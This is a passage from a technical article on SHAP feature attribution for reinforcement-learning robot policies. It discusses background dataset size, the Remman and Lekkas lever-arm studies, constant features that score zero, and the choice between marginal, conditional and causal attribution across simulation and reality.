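Because computing time grows with the background, Engelhardt and colleagues tested how small it can be without making the scores much less accurate. They used trained policies for six simulated tasks with 8 to 27 features: landing a spacecraft on the moon, and making five different robots move forward quickly. For each task they did the following:

1. They recorded 10 episodes as a reservoir, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot.
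2. They reduced the reservoir to between 1 and 1,000 points. They either picked states at random or used k-means clustering, which groups similar states and replaces each group with its centre.
3. They calculated KernelSHAP scores for a fixed set of 1,000 states from other episodes.
4. They compared these scores with those from the 1,000-point background. The error was the root mean square difference, measured in standard deviations of the action.

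Results barely varied across five runs of each test. With random sampling, the error fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of background points, so using four times as many points roughly halved it. SHAP's documentation gives the same rule of thumb.

Clustering mostly did better than random sampling. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the fitted curves give an error of about 0.15 with 10 random states and 0.07 with 10 cluster centres. With 100 of each, the errors are about 0.05 and 0.01. Clustering took at most a few minutes, while calculating the scores could take hours.

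A random sample of 10 states may contain several that are nearly the same and none from an important part of the motion, whereas clustering spreads the points out. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) supports this reasoning. It uses kernel thinning instead of clustering to choose a small set of states that represents the whole background, and it also gets more accurate explanations than random sampling. One drawback of cluster centres is that, as averages, they can contain values that never occur in a real state. The contact signal for each of the lander's legs is either 0 or 1, but it could be 0.3 in a cluster centre unless the software rounds it.

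With five or more points, the error stayed below the threshold that Engelhardt and colleagues chose, which was the standard deviation of the scores. This threshold is lenient, because replacing every score with the overall average would remove all differences between features and still produce an error only about as large as the threshold. Five points may be enough for a rough picture, but features with similar scores could still swap ranks.

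*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) more cautiously recommended using as large a background dataset as possible. It found that larger backgrounds gave more stable scores and rankings in tests of one network on one dataset outside reinforcement learning.

### Why a handful of real runs may not be enough

The five points in the experiment summarized 10 whole episodes, so these results don't show that five recorded states, or a few short runs, are enough to explain a robot. The 1,000-point background used for comparison came from the same episodes, so the error measures only what was lost by shrinking the reservoir. If none of the 10 episodes had included a fall, every background would have lacked falls, and the measured error could still have been close to zero.

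Some of the policies were also very consistent. Hopper's return averaged about 3,660 over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of only 6. Ten episodes of such a policy may well represent the rest, but a physical robot that sometimes slips or overshoots probably needs more.

Correlation between consecutive states makes short recordings even less informative. If the correlation between one step and the next is ρ, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, N consecutive states determine an average about as well as

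N × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent states. With ρ = 0.99, 1,000 consecutive states are worth about five independent ones. The sampling in the experiment largely avoided this problem because it picked states from all over the reservoir.

Some features don't change at all during a run. The lever arm's target angle is fixed at the start, so five runs provide only five target angles, however many steps the engineer records. The uncertainty of any average over the background, such as the policy's average action, has two parts:

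variance of the average = B / R + W / (R × m)

Here B is the variance between runs, W is the variance within a run, R is the number of runs, and m is the number of independent states per run. If B and W are both 0.04 and the engineer has four runs with 50 independent states each, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is 0.101. Making the runs 10 times as long lowers it only to 0.100, but recording 10 times as many runs lowers it to 0.032.

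Rare situations also require more runs. If the robot overshoots in one run in 10 on average, there is a 35% chance that 10 independent runs will contain no overshoot. With 30 runs, the chance falls to 4%.

The number of runs needed varies by policy, but research on success rates gives rough figures. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, calculates that when the true success rate is 50%, 10 trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 trials reduce it to about 10. *Physical AI* reports that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes 356 independent trials per policy. The unit to count depends on the question. For claims about objects the robot has never handled, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects instead of trials, and suggests 93 for an estimate within 10 percentage points.

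These numbers don't apply directly to attributions, whose scores may vary more or less than success does. An engineer can measure that variation by leaving out one run at a time and recalculating the ranking. If the top two features swap when one run is left out, the ranking isn't reliable yet. Resampling whole runs at random can also give a confidence interval for each score, but *HolidayFactory 1.0* cautions that such uncertainty estimates can be unreliable with few runs.

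### Thousands of states, one action

Even a very large set of runs can be uninformative if the policy always takes the same action. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded 1,000 episodes for each of several game-playing agents and used SHAP to score the 16 numerical features that a neural network had extracted from the screen. One agent trained with a method called A2C took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man, and another took action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states of RoadRunner. For both agents, the scores were negligible for every feature.

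This follows from the dummy condition, which gives every feature a score of zero when no mixture of explained and background values changes the action. The features may still matter in states that the agent didn't reach. The importance formula from Engelhardt and colleagues is undefined here, because it divides each score by the standard deviation of the action, which is zero.

Recording more episodes of the same kind wouldn't help. Qian and colleagues treat the comparisons based on these runs as uninformative. An engineer can spot the problem by counting how often each action occurs before calculating any scores. It may then help to explain the probability of the chosen action, which can vary even when the choice doesn't, or to record runs from different starting states.

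## What did attributions over a real robot's runs show?

Remman and Lekkas trained the lever policy in simulators and tested it both in simulation and on a physical arm, but calculated attributions only from the physical runs. Their results show how much an engineer can learn from five real runs, and how a fixed test rig can make features the policy needs look unimportant.

### From the simulators to the arm

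The robot was an OpenMANIPULATOR-X, a small arm with four joints and a gripper. A rotary sensor measured the angle of the real lever. For the simulators, Remman and Lekkas built a 3D model of the lever and set its friction and other physical properties by trial and error.

In each run, the lever started at a random angle between −1 and 1 radian, and the target was another random angle in this range, more than 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from the starting angle. If the position of the lever's base and its distance from the gripper took three numbers each, 12 of the 20 features were joint angles and velocities, presumably including the gripper's.

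The policy could not turn the first joint, which swings the whole arm around its base, so the arm moved only up and down and back and forth. The correct angle for this joint follows directly from the lever's position, so the policy didn't have to learn it, which made training faster.

Training was difficult because an arm that moves at random rarely brings the lever close enough to the target to earn a reward better than −1. Remman and Lekkas used hindsight experience replay, which changes the target after the fact. If the target is 0.8 radians and the arm leaves the lever at 0.3, the run fails, but it would have succeeded with a target of 0.3. For every recorded step, the technique stores four extra copies in which an angle that the lever reached later in the run replaces the target. Half of the training runs also started with the gripper in position to grasp the lever.

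Training began with 50 rounds of 30 runs each in PyBullet, a fast simulator that was less accurate for this task. It continued for 300 runs in Gazebo, which was slower but closer to the real rig. The policy then controlled the physical arm without further training.

The position of the lever's base varied between training runs but never changed on the real rig, where a wooden plate held both the arm and the lever.

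### Five runs on each platform

For the test, Remman and Lekkas picked five random pairs of start and target angles and used each pair once in PyBullet, once in Gazebo and once on the physical arm. In both simulators, the policy moved the lever smoothly in all five runs, though somewhat more slowly in Gazebo. The physical arm did worse:

| Run | Angle from start to target | Initial distance from gripper to lever | Problems on the physical arm |
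|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 rad (70°) | 0.267 m | None reported |
| 2 | 1.57 rad (90°) | 0.176 m | Overshot, then grasped the lever's base |
| 3 | 1.03 rad (59°) | 0.174 m | Overshot |
| 4 | 0.44 rad (25°) | 0.183 m | Overshot |
| 5 | 1.15 rad (66°) | 0.251 m | None reported |

In run 2, the arm pushed the lever too far, reached too low when it tried to correct this, and gripped the base instead of the lever. Remman and Lekkas still call the real performance comparable to simulation in most runs, which is fair if the overshoot in run 4 counts as minor.

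They suspect that the simulators had the wrong friction and dimensions for the lever. This is plausible, since the same push would move the real lever further if it turns more easily than the simulated one, and the gripper may close in the wrong place if the lever's real shape differs from the model. But they didn't test this explanation. They could have done so, for example, by lowering the friction in Gazebo to see whether the simulated arm would overshoot too. A delay in the motors could also cause an overshoot, and an error in the hand-measured position could cause a low grasp.

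The arm overshot in three of the five runs, and those were the three where the gripper started closest to the lever. This could be a coincidence, since three overshoots would fall on the three closest starts one time in 10 by chance. If it isn't, friction can't be the whole explanation, because the lever had the same friction in every run.

Remman and Lekkas suggest two ways to improve performance on the real robot. One is to train on the physical arm, if this can be made safe. The other is to vary the simulated physics from run to run and give the policy a memory, so that it can estimate how the lever behaves in each run.

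### Which features scored highest?

Remman and Lekkas used Deep SHAP to explain physical run 1, with runs 2 to 5 as the background. If each run lasted about 50 steps, the background had about 200 states, but they came from only four runs, three of which included an overshoot.

The lever's current angle and target angle had the largest scores. The horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever's base came next. The joint angles contributed little, which surprised Remman and Lekkas because three of the four actions turn the joints.

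Remman and Lekkas point out that the high scores for the two lever angles agree with intuition. But we learn little about this particular policy from them, because any policy that can reach arbitrary targets has to use both angles.

The sizes of these scores also depend heavily on the background. Lundberg and Lee give a simple formula for a policy that is a weighted sum of its features:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of feature i over the background)

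Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i. Suppose a joint command is 0.5 × (target angle − lever angle), and both angles average 0.1 over the background. When the lever reaches a target of 0.8, the command is zero, but the target angle scores 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35 and the lever angle scores −0.35. The plot would show two tall bands even though the arm no longer needs to move. The actual policy's scores can behave the same way, although the policy is not a weighted sum.

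The target angle's score is especially sensitive to the choice of runs, because the background contains only four targets. In the example, the same policy with a target of 0.15 instead of 0.8 would give the target angle a score of only 0.025 at every step. In run 1, the lever had to turn 1.22 radians within a range of −1 to 1, so the target was at least 0.22 radians from the middle. The average of four random targets tends to be closer to the middle, so run 1 probably favoured a high score for the target angle. An engineer could check this by explaining each of the five runs in turn, with the other four as background.

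The joint angles may have scored low partly because of the method. Remman and Lekkas note that SHAP treats the features as independent, although the joint angles help determine where the gripper is. In a follow-up, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021), Remman, Strümke and Lekkas used the same robot with only eight features and found that the joint angles generally scored higher when the calculation accounted for dependencies between features.

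Remman and Lekkas also doubt that a single tool can explain every problem in robotics, and suggest adapting the explanation to its use. One idea is to describe the arm in terms people understand more easily, such as gripper position instead of joint angles. Remman later worked on explanations of why a robot did A rather than B. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) deals with counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that would have led the robot to act differently.

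### Why a constant feature scores zero

The three numbers for the position of the lever's base were the same in every state from the physical rig, so their scores had to be exactly zero at every step, no matter how the policy used them.

To prove this for Shapley values, suppose that feature i has the value k in the explained state x and in every background state b. Take any subset S of the other features. The calculation of v(S) copies feature i from the background, which gives k. The calculation of v(S ∪ {i}) copies it from the explained state, which also gives k. All the other features are the same in both calculations, so for every background state

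π(x_S, xᵢ, b_rest) = π(x_S, bᵢ, b_rest)

Averaging over the background gives v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S). The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which are all zero, so φᵢ = 0.

The proof works for any policy π. It uses the definition of v that *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls Random Baseline Shapley. The result also holds for conditional attribution, which averages only over recorded states that match the explained state in the present features. Requiring a match on a constant feature doesn't exclude any states, so the average stays the same.

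Deep SHAP only approximates Shapley values, so it needs a separate argument. For each background state, the score is a multiplier times xᵢ − bᵢ. This difference is always k − k = 0, so the average score is also zero.

A simplified policy shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a command is

a = 2(d − g)

where d is the distance from the arm to the lever's base and g is how far forward the gripper is, both in metres. The explained state has d = 0.30 and g = 0.10, so the command is 0.40. The table compares a background from a fixed rig with one from a simulator that moves the lever between runs.

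| | Fixed rig | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average d in the background | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Average g in the background | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average command | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Score of d | 0 | 0.16 |
| Score of g | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The policy depends on d as strongly as on g, and moving the lever 5 cm further away would raise the command by 0.1. Yet d scores zero when the background comes from the fixed rig, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the policy ignores a feature.

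Integrated gradients also gives a score of zero to features at their baseline value, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) suggests averaging the scores over many baselines. This doesn't help with the lever's base, because its position is the same in all the background states.

Three other features of the lever policy were probably affected too, because the first joint never moved. Its angle, its velocity and the sideways distance from the gripper to the lever's base should have stayed constant apart from sensor noise. Counting the three numbers for the base, up to six of the 20 features would score at or near zero for reasons unrelated to the policy.

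Attribution would also not reveal an error in the hand-measured position. If Remman and Lekkas had entered the height of the base one centimetre too low, the policy would have acted on the wrong height in all five runs, perhaps reaching too low for the lever, but the height's attribution would still have been zero.

Zero is the right score for the position of the base if an engineer wants to know why the arm moved differently at two moments on the same rig, because the base was in the same place at both. But the score doesn't show whether the policy relies on that position. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution. For a fixed rig, it would also help to list the features that never varied separately, instead of ranking them with a score of zero.

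An engineer can test whether the policy uses the position of the base by feeding it altered states and checking whether its actions change. The distance from the gripper to the base has to change along with the position, or the policy will receive an impossible state. Recording more runs on the same plate wouldn't help.

### Could run 1 explain what went wrong in the others?

Run 1 had no reported overshoot, and its scores explain only the commands that the policy gave in that run. The runs that went wrong affect these scores only through the background. Suppose 30 of the 200 background states come from the failed correction in run 2, and the command to one joint was −0.05 in those states instead of 0.05. This would lower the background average by 0.015, so the scores for that joint would add up to 0.015 more at every step of run 1. The plot would not show that this increase came from run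 2.

Explaining run 2 directly would be more useful and would require no new runs, but it might not reveal the cause of the overshoot. Friction isn't one of the 20 features, so it can't receive a score. The lever's speed isn't a feature either, so the policy couldn't directly observe whether the lever was still moving after a push. If the lever moved further than in training, attribution could show which features led to the push, but not why the push had a larger effect.

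For that, an engineer would need to compare run 2 with its simulated counterpart, which had the same start and target angles. If the arm and lever were in nearly the same state in both runs and the policy gave nearly the same command, but the real lever moved further, the cause would lie in the physics or in how the motors carried out the command. If the commands already differed, the engineer could use attribution with the simulated state as the only background state. The scores would divide the difference between the two commands among the features.

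Attribution is better suited to the low grasp that followed, because the policy's own commands lowered the gripper to the base. Scores for those steps could show whether the vertical distance, the lever angle or something else contributed most to the downward movement. They still couldn't show whether the policy had learned the wrong dimensions from the simulated lever or had little practice correcting an overshoot.

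Remman and Lekkas compared the policy's performance on three platforms but calculated scores only for runs on the real robot. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the lever angle and target angle would also have ranked highest in the Gazebo simulator, or whether the joint angles would have scored as low there. Their later paper, *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, doesn't answer these questions either. It reports SHAP scores for the laser readings of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a simulated environment.

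## What happens when the recorded features depend on one another?

A robot's features are rarely independent, because the same few moving parts determine many of them. In their follow-up study of the lever task, Remman and colleagues trained a policy with eight features: three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The arm's links have fixed lengths, so the three joint angles determine the gripper's position. If the lever's base stays in place, they also determine both distances.

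### Impossible states

KernelSHAP ignores dependencies between features when it fills in absent ones. Suppose the gripper is 2 cm from the lever in the explained state and 20 cm away in a background state. If the joint angles are present and the distances absent, the policy receives angles that put the gripper 2 cm from the lever and distances that put it 20 cm away, which is impossible for a real arm. The eight features have 256 subsets, and in only 16 of them are the joint angles and distances all present or all absent. The other 240 lead to impossible states unless the values happen to agree.

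Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe the problem of dependent features in general terms in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If n features depend on only d underlying quantities, every real state satisfies n − d constraints, and a mixture of two states usually breaks them. Training never included such mixtures, so the policy's response to them may be arbitrary. Two policies can therefore behave identically in every real state and still get different marginal scores.

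For example, suppose feature 2 always equals feature 1, and compare these two policies:

P: a = x₁
Q: a = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)

The bracket is zero in every real state, so a robot would move the same way and earn the same reward with either policy. In a state where both features are 1, with a background where both average 0, the marginal scores are 1 and 0 for P but 6 and −5 for Q. An engineer who saw the scores for Q might conclude that the two features pull the robot in opposite directions, which never happens in a run.

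### Three ways to fill in absent features

One response is to keep the Shapley formula and change v(S), the policy's average output when only the features in S are present. The three main versions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ π(x_S, X_rest) ]
conditional: v(S) = E[ π(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]
causal: v(S) = E[ π(x_S, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here E is an average over recorded states X. Marginal attribution, the version KernelSHAP uses, fills in the absent features with values from all background states. Conditional attribution uses only states in which the present features have the same values as in the state being explained, so each combination of present and filled-in features is a possible state.

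Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed causal attribution in *Causal Shapley Values*. It is based on what would happen if somebody set the present features to their explained values. Any features that these affect would change accordingly, and all others would keep their usual distribution. The "do" marks this difference between setting a value and observing it. An engineer who observes a distance of 2 cm can infer that the joint angles are probably those of an outstretched arm, but overwriting the distance reading with 2 cm doesn't move the joints.

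Marginal attribution can be confused with causal attribution because many papers call it "interventional". It intervenes on the numbers that enter the model, whereas causal attribution intervenes on the quantities in the world that those numbers measure.

A policy that outputs the value of feature 1 shows how the three versions differ. In this example, feature 2 always equals feature 1, both are 1 in the explained state, and both average 0 over the background.

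| | v(neither) | v(feature 1) | v(feature 2) | v(both) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Causal, if feature 1 drives feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Causal, if feature 2 drives feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With marginal attribution, feature 2 scores zero because the policy doesn't use it. With conditional attribution, if feature 2 is 1, feature 1 must be 1 too, so the average command is 1 even when only feature 2 is present. Whichever feature is added first raises the average command from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5.

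The causal scores depend on which feature affects the other. If feature 1 affects feature 2, setting feature 2 to 1 leaves feature 1 at its average of 0. If feature 2 affects feature 1, as when a joint angle affects a distance, setting feature 2 changes feature 1 and therefore the command. Marginal attribution always leaves out this indirect effect.

Heskes and colleagues consider two other explanations for the dependence. If an unrecorded third quantity drives both features, setting one doesn't change the other, and the scores are 1 and 0. If the features influence each other, the scores are 0.5 and 0.5. All four cases can produce the same recorded runs, so an engineer has to get the causal structure from something other than those runs.

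Their main example is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Marginal attribution gave nearly the same explanation for both days, crediting mostly temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal scores also credited the season, which affects the temperature.

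An asymmetric variant of causal attribution averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example with two features, it gives feature 2 the whole score of 1 if feature 2 drives feature 1. Heskes and colleagues think this variant may suit events with a clear order in time, but warn that it is sensitive to mistakes in the causal structure. Even adding a link of zero strength can change the scores. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, adding such a link changed them from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2.

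### The second lever study

Remman and colleagues compared KernelSHAP with causal attribution on the physical arm. They trained the policy in the same two simulators as before, with fewer features mainly to make the scores easier to interpret. They then recorded 15 real test runs and chose three moments to explain:

- Pushing (run 1): the arm pushes the lever with a closed gripper.
- Grasping (run 3): the gripper closes on the lever.
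- Pulling (run 3): the arm pulls the lever towards the target just after grasping it.

The other 13 runs served as the background, so no explained moment shared a run with the background states.

For causal attribution, they arranged the features in this order, in which each group can influence the groups after it:

1. the target angle
2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the two distances to the lever
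4. the lever's current angle

They assumed that features in the same group influence each other and that no unrecorded quantity drives any of them.

Causal attribution generally gave larger scores to the joint angles and smaller scores to the distances than KernelSHAP did. The difference was clearest in the pulling event, where the two distances made up more than half of the total KernelSHAP score for three of the four actions. During grasping, however, the second joint angle had about the same scores with both methods, and the third joint angle scored higher with KernelSHAP for the third action.

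KernelSHAP and causal attribution both ranked the lever angle among the most important features during pushing. During grasping, KernelSHAP ranked it highest and causal attribution ranked it lowest. Remman and colleagues call this curious, because the arm can hardly grasp a lever without using its position. They suspect that causal attribution moved part of the lever angle's credit to features earlier in the order.

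The order may be wrong for that moment, because no single order fits the whole task. When the arm pushes or pulls the lever, the joints drive the lever angle. While the arm is still reaching for the lever, the lever angle influences the joints, because the policy moves them to wherever the lever is.

Remman and colleagues point out two other flaws in the order. The target angle has no causal connection to any other feature, but the software required a place for it. They put it first and expected it to have almost no indirect effect, and its scores were similar with both methods. The order also implies that the joint angles influence the gripper opening, which isn't necessarily true. The software couldn't represent two features that both affect a third but not each other.

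The assumption about features in the same group is also doubtful for the joint angles. A separate motor turns each joint, so setting one by hand wouldn't turn the others. If the angles vary together in the recorded runs, it's probably because the policy moves the joints together. The policy's earlier commands would then be a common cause, so the calculation should leave the other joints unchanged when it sets one.

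How the software estimates the dependence also matters. Heskes and colleagues' implementation assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which allows only linear relationships between them. Remman adapted this implementation for the lever study, and if the adapted version kept the assumption, it could miss part of the arm's geometry. For example, if a single link of length L swings equally far to both sides, its forward reach is L cos(q), where q is the joint angle. The angle determines the reach exactly, but their correlation is zero, so they would be independent under a fitted normal distribution.

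### Is agreement with intuition evidence of accuracy?

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal attribution can produce explanations that agree better with human intuition. They argue that three of the four actions turn the joints, and it is hard to control something without knowing where it is. But the policy could work out much of where the joints are from the distances. The policy may well need both the distances and the joint angles, since the angles also give the arm's orientation, but that doesn't determine how large either score should be.

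The agreement also follows partly from the engineer's assumptions, and to that extent it can't confirm them. Remman and colleagues put the joint angles before the distances, and causal attribution credits features earlier in the order for their indirect effects. In the two-feature example, reversing the direction of influence changes the score of feature 2 from 0 to 0.5 without any change to the policy. The comparison also covers only three time steps from two runs.

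Evidence from outside robotics suggests that people's impressions of an explanation are a poor guide to its quality. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight versions of the Shapley value. Over 3,735 case reviews, no version reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions, but several made them more confident. One version that participants found especially clear draws each absent feature separately, which removes all dependence between features. Measures of how faithfully the scores reflect the model didn't predict which explanations people would find clear. The study covered financial and medical risks and didn't include causal attribution.

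A better test would use a policy whose correct scores are known. Researchers have run such tests on simple models, but they disagree about which scores are correct.

### True to the model or true to the data?

The dispute goes back to the paper that introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional average, but KernelSHAP assumes the features are independent and so calculates a marginal average. Two papers from 2019 drew opposite conclusions from this mismatch.

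Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, regard the marginal average as a poor approximation that can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. They developed several ways to estimate the conditional average instead, and they suggest combining the scores of dependent features into one. For the lever arm, an engineer could combine the scores of the joint angles and the distances into a single score for the arm's position. This would remove much of the disagreement between the two methods, which differed mostly in how they divided credit among these features.

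Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal average is the right one. They distinguish the quantities in the world from the numbers that enter the algorithm. Even when the quantities depend on one another, a programmer can change one input number without changing the others, and only the inputs cause the output. They use nearly the same example as the table above to show that conditional attribution can give credit to a feature the model ignores.

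Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but all seven got nonzero conditional scores. They also showed that conditional attribution can fail with continuous data. If the explained state has no feature value that exactly matches one in another recorded state, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. Noisy joint sensors could easily produce such data. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close the values must be to count.

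Frye and colleagues defend conditional attribution with a test on artificial data. Each normal data point had 20 noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the unusual points, the first five readings were centred on the opposite value. A detector identified every unusual point, and a correct explanation should give those five readings the highest scores. Marginal attribution failed to do so for a quarter of the points with the least noise and two thirds of those with the most. It failed because it mixed readings from different points, which created combinations that the detector also flagged as unusual. Conditional attribution made far fewer errors.

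They also showed that marginal scores can hide a dependence. They retrained an income-prediction network so that it no longer relied directly on sex. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the network still made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, presumably because other features carried the same information.

These tests don't settle the dispute, because each used a standard that favoured one side. Janzing and colleagues tested both methods on linear models and defined the correct score as each feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the marginal score for such a model. Frye and colleagues chose a detector that responds to broken dependencies, which is the worst case for a method that breaks them. They also knew the exact distribution of their artificial data, whereas an engineer with 13 recorded runs doesn't know the distribution those runs came from.

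*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) concludes that neither marginal nor conditional attribution is satisfactory. Marginal attribution relies on states the model was never trained on, and conditional scores depend on which features the engineer includes. In the example with two equal features, adding a third copy would lower each conditional score from 1/2 to 1/3. Logging the same angle in both degrees and radians would therefore make the angle look less important.

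Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attribution depends on the application. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when marginal attribution ranked the features, which makes it more useful to applicants who want to know what to change. For biological research, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional attribution found more of the 40 than marginal attribution did when the model used only a few genes from each correlated group. But marginal attribution did about as well with a different type of model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

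According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal attribution measures how the output would change if somebody forced a feature to another value, while conditional attribution measures how the expected output changes once the feature's value is known. Marginal attribution can be practical for a robot. If a joint sensor sticks, the policy actually receives an angle that contradicts the distances, and its response to this "impossible" state determines what the arm does next. An engineer who wants to know how a joint's actual position influences the policy in normal operation needs causal attribution, because moving the joint also changes the distances.

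Later methods are meant to avoid the choice or reduce its drawbacks. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the score so that an explanation can cover both the model and the dependencies between features. *RelShap* keeps marginal attribution but enforces known constraints. In its example, an applicant's age determines their life stage, yet KernelSHAP combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older" and ranked life stage as the most important feature. With the constraint enforced, life stage scored zero and age ranked first.

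The same idea would suit the lever arm, since the software could calculate the distances from the joint angles whenever all three are present. However, the engineer would probably have to supply the geometry by hand. *RelShap* can search the data for constraints, but it accepts one if each value of a feature occurs with only one value of another. Almost every value in continuous sensor readings occurs only once, so nearly any pair of features would pass this test.

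Marginal attribution is still the usual choice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of the widely used TreeSHAP software calculate it by default. Two packages that estimate conditional importance don't provide confidence intervals with proven coverage, so it's hard to tell whether a difference between features is real or due to estimation error.

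Chen and colleagues note that the two approaches agree when the features are independent, and they suggest rebuilding models around independent features. An engineer could train the lever policy without the distances, for example. But this would produce a different policy, whose scores wouldn't explain the one already running on the arm.

### What simulators add

An engineer with a simulator can carry out the interventions that causal attribution methods otherwise have to estimate. To find the effect of a joint angle, the engineer can load a recorded state, set the joint to its angle in the state being explained, let the simulator recalculate the distances, and feed the result to the policy. Repeating this for many recorded states and subsets of features gives v(S) without assuming a normal distribution or a single causal order for all features. Setting the target angle would change no other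 feature, so the engineer would not have to decide where it belongs in such an order.

The engineer still has to decide how long to let the simulator run after each change. If it only recalculates the geometry, the lever stays where it was. If it runs for half a second, the arm may push the lever and change its angle, so the effect measured for the joint angle can include its effect through the lever.

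Simulated interventions can also show which connections exist. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) describes a method by Lee and colleagues that intervenes in an approximate simulator to find which state variables affect a task's outcome, then trains policies on only those variables. *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2024) instead reports connections learned from simulated data. Turning the arm's first joint strongly affected that joint's angle and an object's position, and switching the arm's magnet changed the object's height. Turning another joint had almost no effect on the object's colour. These unsurprising results are a useful check on the method before anyone applies it to a system whose connections are unknown.

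A causal order that is correct in the simulator may still be wrong on the physical machine, for several reasons:

- Measurement: a simulator can read the distance to the lever directly from its own state. If the software on the physical arm calculates it from the joint sensors, a faulty sensor changes the distance feature although the gripper hasn't moved. If a camera measures the distance instead, the same fault leaves it unchanged.
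- Forces: in a simulator with ideal motors, the joints move the lever and the lever never moves the joints. A stiff real lever may push the arm back a little, so the influence runs both ways.
- Delays: if the lever angle arrives later than the joint angles, it reflects where the arm was a moment ago, and the joint angles in the same state no longer determine it.
- Unrecorded causes: a drop in the supply voltage could slow all the motors at once and make the joint angles vary together. The simulator contains such a cause only if somebody has added it.

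*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) includes unrecorded causes in its causal model of a robot policy. In this model, observations influence the action, and the action and unmeasured outside variables together produce the next observations. The model also covers multiple time steps, while the order in the lever study covers only one. On the physical arm, the lever angle at one step influences the joint angles at the next through the policy's command, and the joint angles then influence the lever.

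An engineer can test some of these connections on the machine by switching off the motors, turning one joint by hand to see which other readings change, and turning the lever to see whether the joints move with it. These tests can't cover every state, and contact may behave differently at full speed, but they can reveal an incorrect order before it affects the scores.

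## Does a policy get the same explanation in simulation and in reality?

As the road sign example showed, attributions depend on the mix of recorded states, which can change with the environment even if the policy stays the same. An engineer who gets different explanations in simulation and in reality therefore has to look at the recordings as well as the network.

### The environment as part of the explanation

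Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, and it makes this dependence explicit. If a policy chooses among separate actions, such as turning left or right, the value of a subset S of the features is

v(S) = Σ p(s′ | x_S) × π(s′, a)

Here π(s′, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s′, and p(s′ | x_S) is how often the policy is in state s′, counting only visits in which the features in S have the same values as in the explained state. The sum covers all the states the policy visits. For a continuous action, such as a motor command, the average command replaces the probability. SVERL's standard version is thus a form of conditional attribution that also requires the background to consist of states the policy itself visits, in the proportions in which it visits them.

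The network determines the policy π, but the state distribution p depends on both the policy and its environment. Where the runs start, how slippery the floor is and where the obstacles are all affect how often each state occurs.

The main argument for using the average also depends on how often states are visited. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all policies that see only the features in S, the one defined by v(S) comes closest to the full policy. They measure closeness by the mean squared difference in action probabilities, giving more weight to frequently visited states. Visit frequencies can differ between the simulator and the real machine, so the closest approximation in the simulator may not be the closest on the machine.

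Their example of a driverless vehicle that follows the arrows on road signs shows how much this can matter. Suppose the simulation is the vehicle's usual route, which has only two kinds of sign, one that points right and reads 10 miles and one that points left and reads 2 miles. The real city also has signs that point left and read 10 miles and signs that point right and read 2 miles, and all four kinds are equally common. The table explains why the vehicle turns right at a sign that points right and reads 10 miles.

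| Features known | Probability of turning right, simulation | Probability of turning right, real city |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| arrow | 1 | 1 |
| distance | 1 | 0.5 |
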